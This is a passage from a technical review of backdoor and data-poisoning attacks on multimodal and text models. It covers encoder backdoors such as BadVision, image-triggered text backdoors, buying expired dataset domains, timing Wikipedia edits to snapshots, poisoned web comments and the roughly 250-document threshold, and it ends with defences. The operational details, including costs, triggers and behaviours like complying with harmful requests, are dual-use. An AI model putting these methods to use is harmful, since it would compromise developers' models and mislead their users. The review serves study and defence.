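f′(x + Δ) ≈ f₀(t)

f′(x) ≈ f₀(x)

Here *f₀* is the original encoder and *f′* is the altered one. The altered encoder should produce the target picture's vectors for any image with the trigger and otherwise behave as before. Since the noise already moves images part of the way toward those vectors, the parameters need to change less, much as in Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP. A further training term discourages the encoder from reacting to other noise patterns, which some backdoor scanners look for.

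The attacker can ignore the language model because it receives only the encoder's vectors, not the image. Jain and colleagues describe how ordinary perturbations exploit the same dependence by making the encoder pass misleading vectors to the rest of the model. If a language model can describe the target picture correctly, it will give much the same description of any image with the trigger.

In Liu and Zhang's examples, LLaVA-1.5 describes a bus at a bus stop as a painting of a smiling woman, possibly the Mona Lisa, hanging in a museum. It gives the same caption for a boat, an aeroplane and two children with a pushchair. The attacker wrote none of this text, and the model can keep answering questions as if it had been given the target picture. In a driving example, the real image shows vehicles stopped at a red light. Asked whether it can keep its speed, the backdoored model answers yes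 and describes a clear, tree-lined road. It also answers that turning left is safe.

### How well the altered encoder works

Liu and Zhang tested two encoders, CLIP in LLaVA-1.5 and EVA in MiniGPT-4, on 10,000 images from five datasets. They counted an attempt as successful if the caption mentioned the main subject of the target picture. The table shows the range of results across the datasets, including those for noise alone and for BadEncoder, an older attack that uses a white square as its trigger.

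| What the attacker changed | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the image, with faint noise | 10% to 53% | 0% to 3% |
| The encoder, with a white square as trigger (BadEncoder) | 0% to 4% | 99% to 100% |
| The encoder, with computed noise as trigger (BadVision) | 100% | 98% to 99% |

Judging by the results for noise alone, the altered encoder accounts for most of the effect on LLaVA and nearly all of it on MiniGPT-4. But Liu and Zhang go too far in calling the noise attack ineffective, since it averaged 25% on LLaVA and reached 53% on a collection of photographs taken by blind people. BadEncoder's failure on LLaVA is also hard to interpret, because in that test it ruined the model's captions even without the trigger. A better-tuned version might have done more.

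On ordinary images, BadVision lowered LLaVA's question-answering accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points and its caption scores by 5% to 7%. A developer would be unlikely to notice the drop in caption scores without a clean version for comparison. With the trigger, the caption score on COCO fell from 86.6 to 1.6, and accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 78% to 35%. Guessing accounts for much of that 35%, since the model answered 54% of yes-or-no questions correctly but only 15% of open-ended ones.

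Liu and Zhang also ran DECREE, a scanner for backdoored encoders in which a score below 0.1 suggests a backdoor. The altered CLIP encoder scored 0.220 and the clean one 0.223. This was only one scanner, and they had designed part of the training to defeat scans of that type, so the result is weak evidence about scanners that work differently.

The attack took eight hours and 27 gigabytes of graphics memory, so many individuals could run it. A cruder version took two hours. It makes the encoder produce useless vectors whenever the trigger is present, rather than vectors that imitate a target picture. With the trigger present, LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 fell to 0.5%.

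The main weakness of BadVision is its trigger, a noise pattern. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that images often change as they spread online, which may destroy the pattern. The attacker may therefore need a way to send unaltered files to the finished product, and must also choose the target picture before publishing the encoder.

Data poisoning did not achieve the same result. Liu and Zhang applied Carlini and Terzis's attack and Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP to two smaller CLIP encoders. Poisoning raised the cosine similarity between the vectors for triggered images and the target picture by at most about 0.03, where a similarity of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. BadVision raised it from 0.29 to 0.85 in the main experiment. An encoder can learn from false captions to associate a trigger with "banana", but captions leave out most of a picture's colours, background and layout.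 The comparison is somewhat unfair to the poisoning attacks, which were not designed to reproduce a particular picture.

### Why freezing the encoder preserves the backdoor

Many developers freeze a downloaded encoder to avoid damaging it, as was done for LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. Training then changes only the connector or the language model, so every parameter the attacker set in the encoder stays unchanged, even if the developer's own data is clean.

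Freezing the encoder makes any backdoor already in it harder to remove, but it weakens some attacks that poison the tuning data. It greatly weakened Yuan and colleagues' logo attacks, probably because the encoder could no longer learn to detect the logo.

Unfreezing the encoder may not help much either. Clean training images don't contain the trigger, so training never directly penalises the encoder's response to it, and the backdoor can fade only as a side effect of other changes. Liu and Zhang fine-tuned the altered CLIP encoder on 30,000 clean images for three passes, and the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. Developers who train the encoder with the rest of the model, as Qwen2.5-VL's did, may use far more data, and it is unknown whether the backdoor would survive that.

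### Reaching a text backdoor through an image

The backdoor can also be in the language model, with a word or phrase as its trigger. *Under the Skin* investigates whether an attacker can activate such a backdoor using only an image. The attacker knows the model's parameters and the text trigger, but cannot change the model or the text of the request. The paper does not specify who planted the backdoor, although the person who published the model would be an obvious candidate. The attack would suit a product that lets users upload photographs but supplies the accompanying prompt itself.

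It relies on the fact that many vision-language models put the connector's vectors and those of the words in one sequence. If the backdoor responds to the vector *τ* of a trigger word, it may also respond when a very similar vector comes from the image. The attacker therefore looks for a change *δ* to the image such that, for at least one position *i* in the connector's output,

cᵢ(f(x + δ)) ≈ τ

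where *f* is the vision encoder and *c* is the connector.

The experiments used 13 models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families. For each model, the researchers paired each of four behaviours with each of four text triggers, which gave 208 backdoored models. The behaviours were refusing to answer, insulting the user, complying with harmful requests, and labelling every film review negative. All the fine-tuning data was text, and the vision encoders did not change.

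The researchers obtained most of the reported success rates by inserting the trigger's vectors directly among the image vectors, usually in 10% of the positions, rather than by altering an image. Someone who uploads a photograph cannot do this, so these tests measure whether the language model would respond to such vectors but don't show that an attacker could produce them.

Even with the shortcut, results varied widely. The paper gives usable results for 102 combinations of model, trigger and behaviour (refusals and insults), tested with ordinary photographs and the request "Describe the image". Inserting the vectors raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points in 32 combinations and by 5 points or less in 46. On Gemma 3 (4B), a single inserted vector raised refusals from 0% to 99% with one trigger, while another trigger had no effect.

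Some of the gains were small because the model was already misbehaving without the trigger. For example, InternVL-3 (14B) refused to describe every photograph without a trigger, under all four versions of the refusal backdoor. The text-only fine-tuning had evidently not taught it to suppress the behaviour when an image was present. A developer would notice these refusals at once.

The paper's headline claim is that the image route can raise the attack success rate by up to 330%. That figure is not typical and matches a case on Gemma 3 (4B) in which the original text trigger worked only 18.5% of the time and the inserted vectors worked 80% of the time.

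The researchers tested real changes to images on eight of the backdoored models, with 100 photographs each. They found changes that worked for five of the eight. These worked on all of the photographs for LLaVA-1.6 (13B), on 83% and 48% for two small InternVL models, and on 4% for the other two of the five. For comparison, the researchers searched for changes by computing gradients through the entire model. This method worked on three of the eight models and took about 22 times as much computation per step on LLaVA-1.6 (13B). Both methods ran on backdoored models, so the comparison does not show how much harder it would be to force the same answers from a clean model.

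Llama 3.2 (11B), which was not one of the 13 models, uses cross-attention, so its image vectors enter through separate layers instead of joining the sequence of words. Inserting trigger vectors had no effect on it with ordinary photographs, even when they replaced 90% of the image vectors. This supports the explanation that the attack depends on image vectors and words sharing a sequence, but the evidence comes from only one model.

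Some developers build a vision-language model by attaching an encoder to a downloaded language model. If that language model contained a text backdoor, an attacker might also be able to trigger it through a clean encoder. *Under the Skin* does not test this directly, because the researchers planted their backdoors in finished vision-language models. A developer who attached a new encoder would also train a connector, and probably the language model too, which might weaken the backdoor.

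### Whether a backdoor requires access to training data

Li and colleagues list BadVision under data poisoning, although they say that poisoning assumes access to the training set. Liu and Zhang instead place it among attacks that fine-tune the encoder directly with new loss functions, which they distinguish from attacks that modify the training data and leave the training algorithm unchanged.

Their distinction settles most of the question. Data poisoning requires write access to the victim's training data by definition, but backdoors in general do not. BadVision's attacker does need training data, but any 5,000 ordinary images will do. The developer could keep their own dataset secret and accept no outside contributions, and the backdoor would still be there. (Some attacks that researchers call backdoors change only the model's inputs and involve no training at all.)

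An attacker who tampers with a component has to persuade a developer to choose that particular file, which is not necessarily easier than getting poisoned examples into a dataset. Liu and Zhang assume that developers will choose it and do not measure how often they do. Popular encoders are free to download from their original publishers, so developers have little reason to get an exact copy from a stranger. An attacker might have more success by offering a version adapted to a specialised use or by taking over a trusted publisher's account.

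### Tampered models on public repositories

Attackers have already uploaded harmful models to public repositories, but the best-known incidents involve malicious code rather than learned behaviour. In 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on the public repository Hugging Face whose files could run harmful code. When loaded, one model opened a connection that gave its author remote control of the computer. This was possible because a common file format for models can contain program instructions as well as parameters.

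The "silent backdoor" JFrog described is a backdoor into the computer rather than the model. It takes effect when someone loads the file, whatever images or questions the model later receives. Developers can avoid it by using formats that store only numbers, but these don't protect against BadVision, whose backdoor consists entirely of ordinary parameters.

PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration by the company Mithril Security, is closer to a learned backdoor. The company edited the parameters of GPT-J, an open text model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. It uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from that of the original publisher, EleutherAI. The edited model performed almost the same as the original on the benchmark the company used. The demonstration shows that someone could publish a tampered model under a convincing name, but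 it involved only text, and the only trigger was a question about the altered fact.

Huang and colleagues found an accidental backdoor in an OpenCLIP model, and developers who built on that model could have inherited it without any tampering. The known incidents probably understate how common learned backdoors are compared with malicious code, because an investigator can read code hidden in a file, while a learned backdoor is spread across millions of parameters that look like any others.

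## How outsiders can place examples in a training set, and how many they need

An outsider can poison training data without breaking into the developer's systems, because developers collect much of their data from places where outsiders can write. Anyone can publish a web page, edit Wikipedia, comment under an article or upload a dataset. Getting a developer to collect the poisoned examples and keep them is harder. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that earlier research mostly assumed the attacker could modify the dataset. They investigated whether a person with little money and no inside knowledge could do so.

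### Buying the addresses a dataset points to

Many image collections are too large to distribute, and their publishers may not have the right to copy the pictures. The images in LAION-5B, for example, would take up several hundred terabytes. Publishers therefore release an index of each image's web address and caption. Developers use a program to download the images themselves, sometimes years after the publisher indexed them.

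By the time a developer downloads the images listed in a dataset, some of the websites hosting them have disappeared. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can register it and put any picture at the old address, and the developer's program will store that picture with the original caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's publisher and the developer see different images at the same address. The developer would otherwise have received nothing from an expired address, so each poisoned image adds a false image-caption pair to the training data without replacing a correct one.

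The index is public, so the attacker knows which addresses the developer will request. They don't know when, but owning the domain for a year covers every download in that year.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022 and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. The table gives their results. The percentages are lower bounds, and the approximate number of images that $1,000 would buy is calculated from them.

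| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 453,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 254,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
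| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 200 |

According to the study, $60 would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M for a year, or about 40,000 images at 0.15 cents each. The price per image then rises because the attacker buys the best-value domains first. Raising the budget to $1,000 would add about 163,000 images at roughly 0.6 cents each.

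Older datasets have more expired domains, but new ones have them too. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that $1,000 would buy expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images. Its publishers had taken nearly a year to collect the dataset, and some domains had expired during that time.

Buying domains only helps the attacker if people still download the dataset. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests to them, without serving any images. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's addresses on those domains and those addresses made up at least half of its requests. By this measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. People were still downloading Conceptual Captions at least 29 times a month four years after its release. Developers who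 already had a copy were not at risk.

### Working with captions the attacker cannot change

Carlini and Terzis's attack relied on writing false captions. The buyer of an expired domain cannot write the captions, but can read them in the index before deciding what to buy. To make a model label one picture of a dog "apple", the attacker can find captions that already mention apples and put the dog's picture at the addresses listed with them, which produces the same kind of false pair.

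Carlini and colleagues tested this by changing a local copy of LAION-400M and training a CLIP-type model on it. They chose ten ImageNet labels, such as "apple", that each appeared in at least 1,000 captions for images on cheap domains that were for sale. For each label, they replaced 1,000 of the original images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, with one unrelated image. The paper's appendix gives a rate ten times lower, which does not match the number of images. The trained model gave six of the ten unrelated images the attacker's label. In a second test, they tried to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter classify ten harmless images as sexual or otherwise unsafe, and succeeded with nine. The domains for each test would have cost at most $1,000.

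These success rates are imprecise because they come from ten targets in a single model. If the targets are treated as independent trials, six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%. The experiment still shows that fixed captions don't prevent targeted poisoning, but it did not test a backdoor with a trigger.

The restriction matters more when the attacker needs unusual words. In LAION-Aesthetic, which the Nightshade researchers examined, most nouns appeared in the captions of fewer than 0.04% of the images. If the captions on domains for sale were similar, an attacker with 204,000 images from LAION-400M would have only about 80 captions containing such a noun. They might find more by choosing domains that cover the subject, such as an old website about apples, but they couldn't write a caption about a new product or a private person.

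Split-view poisoning also rules out attacks that depend on the attacker's own text, such as ToxicTextCLIP, which works through the captions, and the persuasion version of Shadowcast, which rewrites them. CBV fits better because it keeps the original captions, but its attacker starts from the original images and would need copies made before the websites disappeared.

A developer who crawls the web directly collects images and captions at the same time, so a website owner can choose both. However, the owner has no public index to check whether the crawler will visit the page or whether the developer will keep it.

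### Timing an edit to a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but other editors usually reverse obvious vandalism. Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site, so dataset builders normally download a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia. If a malicious edit is present when the snapshot reaches the article, it stays in that copy even after editors reverse it on the live site. An attacker can time an edit to be captured in the snapshot, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

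Wikipedia makes snapshots of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, each taking nearly a day. The process goes through the articles in a predictable order at a steady speed, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about 30 minutes. An attacker who edits too early gives editors time to reverse the change, while one who edits too late misses the snapshot. If the attacker makes each edit at a time *a* relative to the prediction, the share that ends up in the snapshot is

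A(a) = average over articles of [probability that the edit survives until the snapshot] × [1 if the edit is in time, otherwise 0]

Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of editing history that about half of reversals happen within five minutes, but roughly a third take more than an hour. They calculated that 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the snapshot with the best choice of *a*. This estimate is deliberately cautious because it counts any edit that might have been late as late. Estimates for 35 other language editions ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of those editions were easier to poison than the English one.

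The 6.5% figure is more useful as the chance that a single attempt to poison a Wikipedia article succeeds than as the share of Wikipedia someone could realistically poison, because the site would limit or ban anyone who edited that fast. An attacker interested in a few articles could try again at the next snapshot. Carlini and colleagues made no edits and trained no model on poisoned articles. For multimodal models, frontrunning is mainly a way to poison the text used to train the language model, although several of the image indexes also include pictures from Wikipedia articles.

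### What the two remedies cost

To prevent split-view poisoning, a publisher can add a cryptographic hash of each image to the index. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. The developer's program recomputes the hash after downloading each image and discards the image if the result does not match the hash in the index.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, six of the ten datasets released such hashes: LAION-400M, the three larger LAION datasets, Conceptual Captions and Conceptual 12M. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, a download program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

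Developers have a good reason not to check downloaded images against the hashes of the originals. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had files identical to the originals. Requiring matching hashes would therefore discard 62% of the available images to stop an attacker who could buy about 0.08% of the dataset for $1,000. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes such as resizing, but an attacker can design an image to match it.

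Publishing hashes also achieves little if nobody checks them. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes before the study, but when Carlini and colleagues examined six popular download programs for each dataset, they found only one per dataset that could verify them.

The paper appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, whose reviewers objected that the attack works only when standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that essentially every large dataset of the previous decade lacked this protection, as did three datasets released after the first version of their paper. The reviewers were right that split-view poisoning exploits a fixable weakness in how people distribute data. But judging by the numbers for Conceptual Captions, the fix probably has large enough drawbacks for many developers to avoid it.

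Wikipedia could counter frontrunning by adding articles to its snapshots in random order. If editors need 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism and the snapshot takes 24 hours, this would protect about 90% of articles from a randomly timed edit (1 − 2.5/24). Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. Carlini and colleagues estimate that 10% of malicious edits would remain after a day's wait, compared with 50% after five minutes. The snapshot would come out later, and articles with few active editors would remain exposed. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report a change to the snapshots.

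The $60 estimate uses domain prices from July 2023 and may differ from the current cost. As a dataset ages, more of its domains expire, which increases exposure. However, anyone who checks the published hashes is protected, and a developer with an old copy doesn't need to download the images again.

### Comments on other people's pages

Split-view poisoning and frontrunning depend on a dataset with a public index or a predictable schedule. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attacker who can rely on neither and leaves comments on many web pages. They simulated this without posting on real websites. They took 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl by Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and replaced existing comments with short poisoned questions and answers. They then processed the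 pages with the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

The chance that a page carries a poisoned comment into the dataset is

P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps them) × P(page passes the filters)

= 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

Filters that apply to the whole page, such as those for language or general quality, cause most of the loss. Pages with their natural comments passed 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than the poisoned pages, so the poison itself caused little of the loss.

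Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, or about 190,000 at their estimated rate. That count includes pages without comment sections, which an attacker could skip. About 4% of pages with comments would carry the poison into the final dataset, so the attacker would need to successfully post roughly 6,300 comments to get 250 poisoned pages.

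Posting those comments might be harder than the calculation suggests. A page can display comments without accepting new ones from strangers, and Graf and colleagues acknowledge that protections against automated posting might not be visible in the stored page. They confirmed that posting works, but only on their own test copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments.

In the same analysis, Graf and colleagues ruled out online advertising as a route. Common Crawl stores a page before the adverts load, so it captures only the empty slots. A crawler that waits for the page to load fully can capture adverts, but the researchers still judged them unsuitable for poisoning text because their main content does not appear in the extracted text.

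A comment normally lets the attacker add text to a page, but not images. That text could influence the language model inside a vision-language model, but it could not by itself plant the image-caption pairs needed to poison CLIP. The page also contains text that the attacker did not write.

### Publishing, labelling and working inside

An attacker can publish a complete dataset instead of relying on a crawler. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, report that Hugging Face hosts more than 100,000 public datasets, so a new one would not look out of place. Guo and colleagues assume this route for CBV. The attacker then controls every image and caption and the proportion of poisoned examples, but someone still has to choose the dataset over others.

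A careful developer might look at some of the images before training on them. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), which presents an attack that makes image generators add a company's logo to their pictures, simulated this check by having evaluators act as someone training a model. They accepted or rejected each image based on its quality, how well it matched its text and whether it seemed manipulated. This is closer to the obstacle facing an attacker who publishes a dataset than the test in *Shadowcast*, which asked people to rate the finished model's answers.

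An annotator paid to compare answers about an image can reverse their ranking, but the developer usually chooses the image and the answers. Someone who contributes whole preference examples, as in Jian and Yang's attack, also controls the image and text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) suggest that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but they note that researchers have studied the practicality of this much less than that of poisoning the web.

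Customers of a fine-tuning service choose the images, requests and answers used for training. The poison affects only their own version of the model, so they can deceive other people only by giving them access to it. Customers may also be the victims, if they uploaded a dataset that came from someone else.

An insider at the developer can add examples after the filters have run, and may know when training will start and how the developer will mix the datasets. If the insider also changes the training procedure, the attack goes beyond data poisoning, and Fendley and colleagues call it model poisoning. They also observe that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. An insider might know it, but someone buying expired domains usually would not.

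| Route | What the attacker controls | What the attacker does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Posting on their own website | Image and caption | Whether and when a crawler collects the page, and whether filters keep it |
| Buying expired domains in an index | Image | Caption, time of download, and whether the developer checks hashes |
| Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot | Article text, briefly | How soon editors reverse the change, and later filtering |
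| Commenting on other people's pages | A piece of the page's text | The rest of the page, crawling and filtering |
| Publishing a dataset | Images, text and proportion of poison | Whether developers choose it, and what they remove |
| Labelling or ranking for a developer | Labels or rankings, and sometimes whole examples | Usually the images, and any quality checks |
| Supplying a customer's fine-tuning data | Image, request and answer | The starting model, the training procedure and the provider's checks |
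| Working inside the developer | Potentially any example, after filtering | Reviews by colleagues and records of changes |

Developers typically train on scraped data early and on ranked or hand-written answers late. The data that strangers can most easily reach is therefore mostly used early, and later training may partly overwrite what the model learned from it. An attacker needs a more specific position, such as a job with a contractor, to reach the late stages, but the datasets there are much smaller.

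### Looking for attacks that have already happened

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used split-view poisoning by searching for domains that had changed owner since the dataset's release and now served different images. Among the domains with more than ten images in Conceptual Captions, they found one match. Its owner had bought it for resale and was serving adverts.

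LAION-400M was harder to check. By August 2022, 183 million of its images had changed at least slightly, on 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains. Carlini and colleagues examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing that looked malicious.

This is reasonable evidence that there were no large, crude attacks on those two datasets up to 2022, but the search would probably miss a small one. Three poisoned pairs were sometimes enough in Carlini and Terzis's targeted attack, and an attacker could spread them over domains too small for the search to include. The evidence also doesn't cover attacks through comments, uploaded datasets or contractors.

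Artists who use Nightshade on their own pictures are the clearest example of people deliberately trying to change what scrapers collect. Many people have downloaded the tool, but download counts don't show how many altered pictures reached a training set or harmed a model.

TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* describes a multimillion-dollar trade in expired domains that supports malware and scams. The security company Infoblox linked 405 domains to the control of infected computers and said they made up about 4% of one group's holdings, which implies that the group held roughly 10,000. These domains served malware rather than poisoned images, but a group with that many could meet the practical requirements of split-view poisoning if it had a reason to.

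### Whether the number or the share matters

The difficulty of all these routes depends on how the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs grows with the dataset. If the attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, larger datasets offer some protection. If a fixed number of examples is enough, larger datasets may make poisoning easier, because the developer collects data from more places that an attacker can reach.

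Souly and colleagues tested this with text models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the training data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They trained 72 models in total, including variants with more or less clean data.

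Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest's, yet the backdoor was about equally strong in both. If the required share had stayed constant, the largest model would have needed over 5,000 poisoned documents.

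A plausible explanation for this result is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model few examples that contradict the backdoor. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may partly offset the dilution of the poisoned examples.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for a different behaviour, switching from English to German, when they continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They saw a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

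In the fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues increased the clean data by adding unrelated, harmless instructions, while keeping the number of harmful requests with correct refusals equal to the number of poisoned examples. The experiment therefore shows that *unrelated* clean data does not dilute the backdoor much, but not what would happen if the developer added thousands more refusals.

This distinction may explain why some attacks depend on the share of examples that are poisoned. Correctly captioned pictures of dogs counteract Nightshade when it targets the word "dog", just as correctly captioned pictures of people counteracted Yang and colleagues' false captions. The success of such attacks probably depends on the ratio of poisoned to clean examples about the same subject. When a backdoor uses a rare trigger, almost no clean examples contain that trigger, whatever the size of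 the dataset.

### How far the figure of 250 extends

Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and measure. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour, such as harmful actions by an AI agent, might need more poisoned examples. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened.

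The figure also doesn't transfer directly to the comments that Graf and colleagues studied, even though they use 250 as their example of a sufficient number. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The poisoned comments averaged 37.5 words, perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 comments would supply only about 3% as much poisoned text. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks, but about two thirds of the false claims survived.

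Graf and colleagues trained text models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poisoned text favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault, and they measured how often the model gave the attacker's preference a higher probability. They report the poison as a share of tokens, but readers can use the training set sizes to compare similar amounts of poison at very different shares.

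| Model size | Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned tokens | Increase in preference before instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar amounts of poison had similar effects, even when the poison's share of the training data differed tenfold. This supports Souly and colleagues' result, at least for small models, in a test with a different behaviour and no trigger. Clean text about these companies is presumably too rare to counteract the poison much.

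Instruction tuning on clean data removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the increase fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. So an attacker who poisons enough data to change a pretrained model may still fail to change how it behaves after instruction tuning.

Shares can also mislead because they depend heavily on what researchers count. Souly and colleagues convert an estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia into about 0.27% of the Dolma dataset. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, and 6.5% of that would be 0.004%. The two results come from different versions of Dolma, and the first is a share of tokens rather than documents.

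### Evidence from models that use images

For contrastive models, the evidence is mixed on whether a fixed number of poisoned examples still works as the dataset grows. Carlini and Terzis found that 300 poisoned pairs kept their effect as the dataset grew to 3 million, but 75 did not. *ToxicTextCLIP* varied the dataset size at a constant poisoning rate. Success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned examples, then levelled off. If only the share of poisoned examples mattered, dataset size should have made little difference, so this shows that the number matters. But because the clean data grew too, it doesn't show that a fixed number would still work in a much larger dataset.

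The targeted attacks by Carlini and his collaborators seem at first to point the other way:

| Dataset | Poisoned pairs | Share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, 3 million pairs | 3 | 0.0001% | About 40% |
| YFCC subset, 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | About 20% |
| LAION-400M, 408 million | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 60% |

The number of poisoned pairs increased more than 300-fold from the first row to the last, while their share only slightly more than doubled. But Carlini and colleagues tested no smaller number on LAION-400M, so the attack may have needed far fewer than 1,000 pairs. The last experiment also used a different image encoder and captions that the attacker could not change.

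Published experiments on vision-language models that generate text often vary the amount of poison without separately varying the amount of clean data. *Phantasia* (2026) presents a backdoor that makes the model answer a question chosen by the attacker, based on what the image actually shows. Increasing the poisoned examples from 1,000 to 3,000 raised success only from 73.07% to 73.27% on visual questions and from 20.42% to 20.51% on captions. These results don't show whether 1,000 examples would be enough in a dataset a hundred times larger.

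*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, retested image triggers that had worked poorly on LLaVA-1.5 when 1% of the training data was poisoned. At about 5%, all of them worked consistently well. However, raising the share of poisoned examples in a dataset of fixed size also raises their number, so either could explain the improvement.

None of these image experiments reproduces Souly and colleagues' design, which keeps the number of poisoned examples fixed while the model and the clean data grow. The figure of 250 may also not carry over to image triggers. When Zhong and colleagues used 250 poisoned examples, their trigger word worked but their white square failed, probably because the encoder barely registered it.

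Whether a backdoor needs a fixed share of the training data may not matter much to an attacker who buys expired domains. Carlini and Terzis successfully backdoored CLIP by poisoning 0.01% of its data. Even if that rate were always necessary, the 40,000 images required for LAION-400M would have cost about $60 in 2023. The question matters far more to an attacker who must write each example by hand or get it past a reviewer. In an instruction-tuning set of a million examples, 0.01% is 100 examples, while the 4.8% that Zhong and colleagues used for their mismatch attack would be 48,000.

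## How defenders filter data, train robustly and repair models

A developer can defend against poisoning by removing examples before training, changing the training itself, or repairing the finished model. Li and colleagues describe how these defences differ in the access they need. Those used before training need only the dataset, those used during training also need control of the run, and most of those used afterwards need the parameters and a small set of clean examples. A developer who trains a model from scratch has all of this, while someone who downloads a finished vision encoder has only the parameters.

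### Filters before training

Developers tune their quality filters to catch accidental noise, such as blurred photographs and garbled captions. Attackers, unlike noise, can adapt to these filters, for example by pairing a sharp photograph with a fluent caption copied from elsewhere.

The filters still catch some poison. Removing repeated images works against Carlini and Terzis's targeted attack, which pairs one image with several captions, because the attacker may be left with a single copy. It doesn't work against their backdoor attack, which uses a different image each time. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, also note that an attacker can evade automatic duplicate removal without weakening the attack. Filters that aren't designed to catch poison also remove some of it, as Graf and colleagues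 found with comments on web pages, but an attacker can make up for random losses by planting more examples. Image hashes don't help against pictures that an attacker posted before the publisher indexed them.

A more relevant filter uses a contrastive model to score how well each image matches its caption, and discards pairs that score below a threshold. A photograph of a dog captioned "a photo of a basketball" should score low. The filter might also catch some poison that looks correct to people. Shadowcast alters a photograph of Biden to have roughly the same vectors as a photograph of Trump, so it should score low with a caption about Biden if the filter uses an encoder like the attacker's. This is inferred from the attack's design and is not a measured result.

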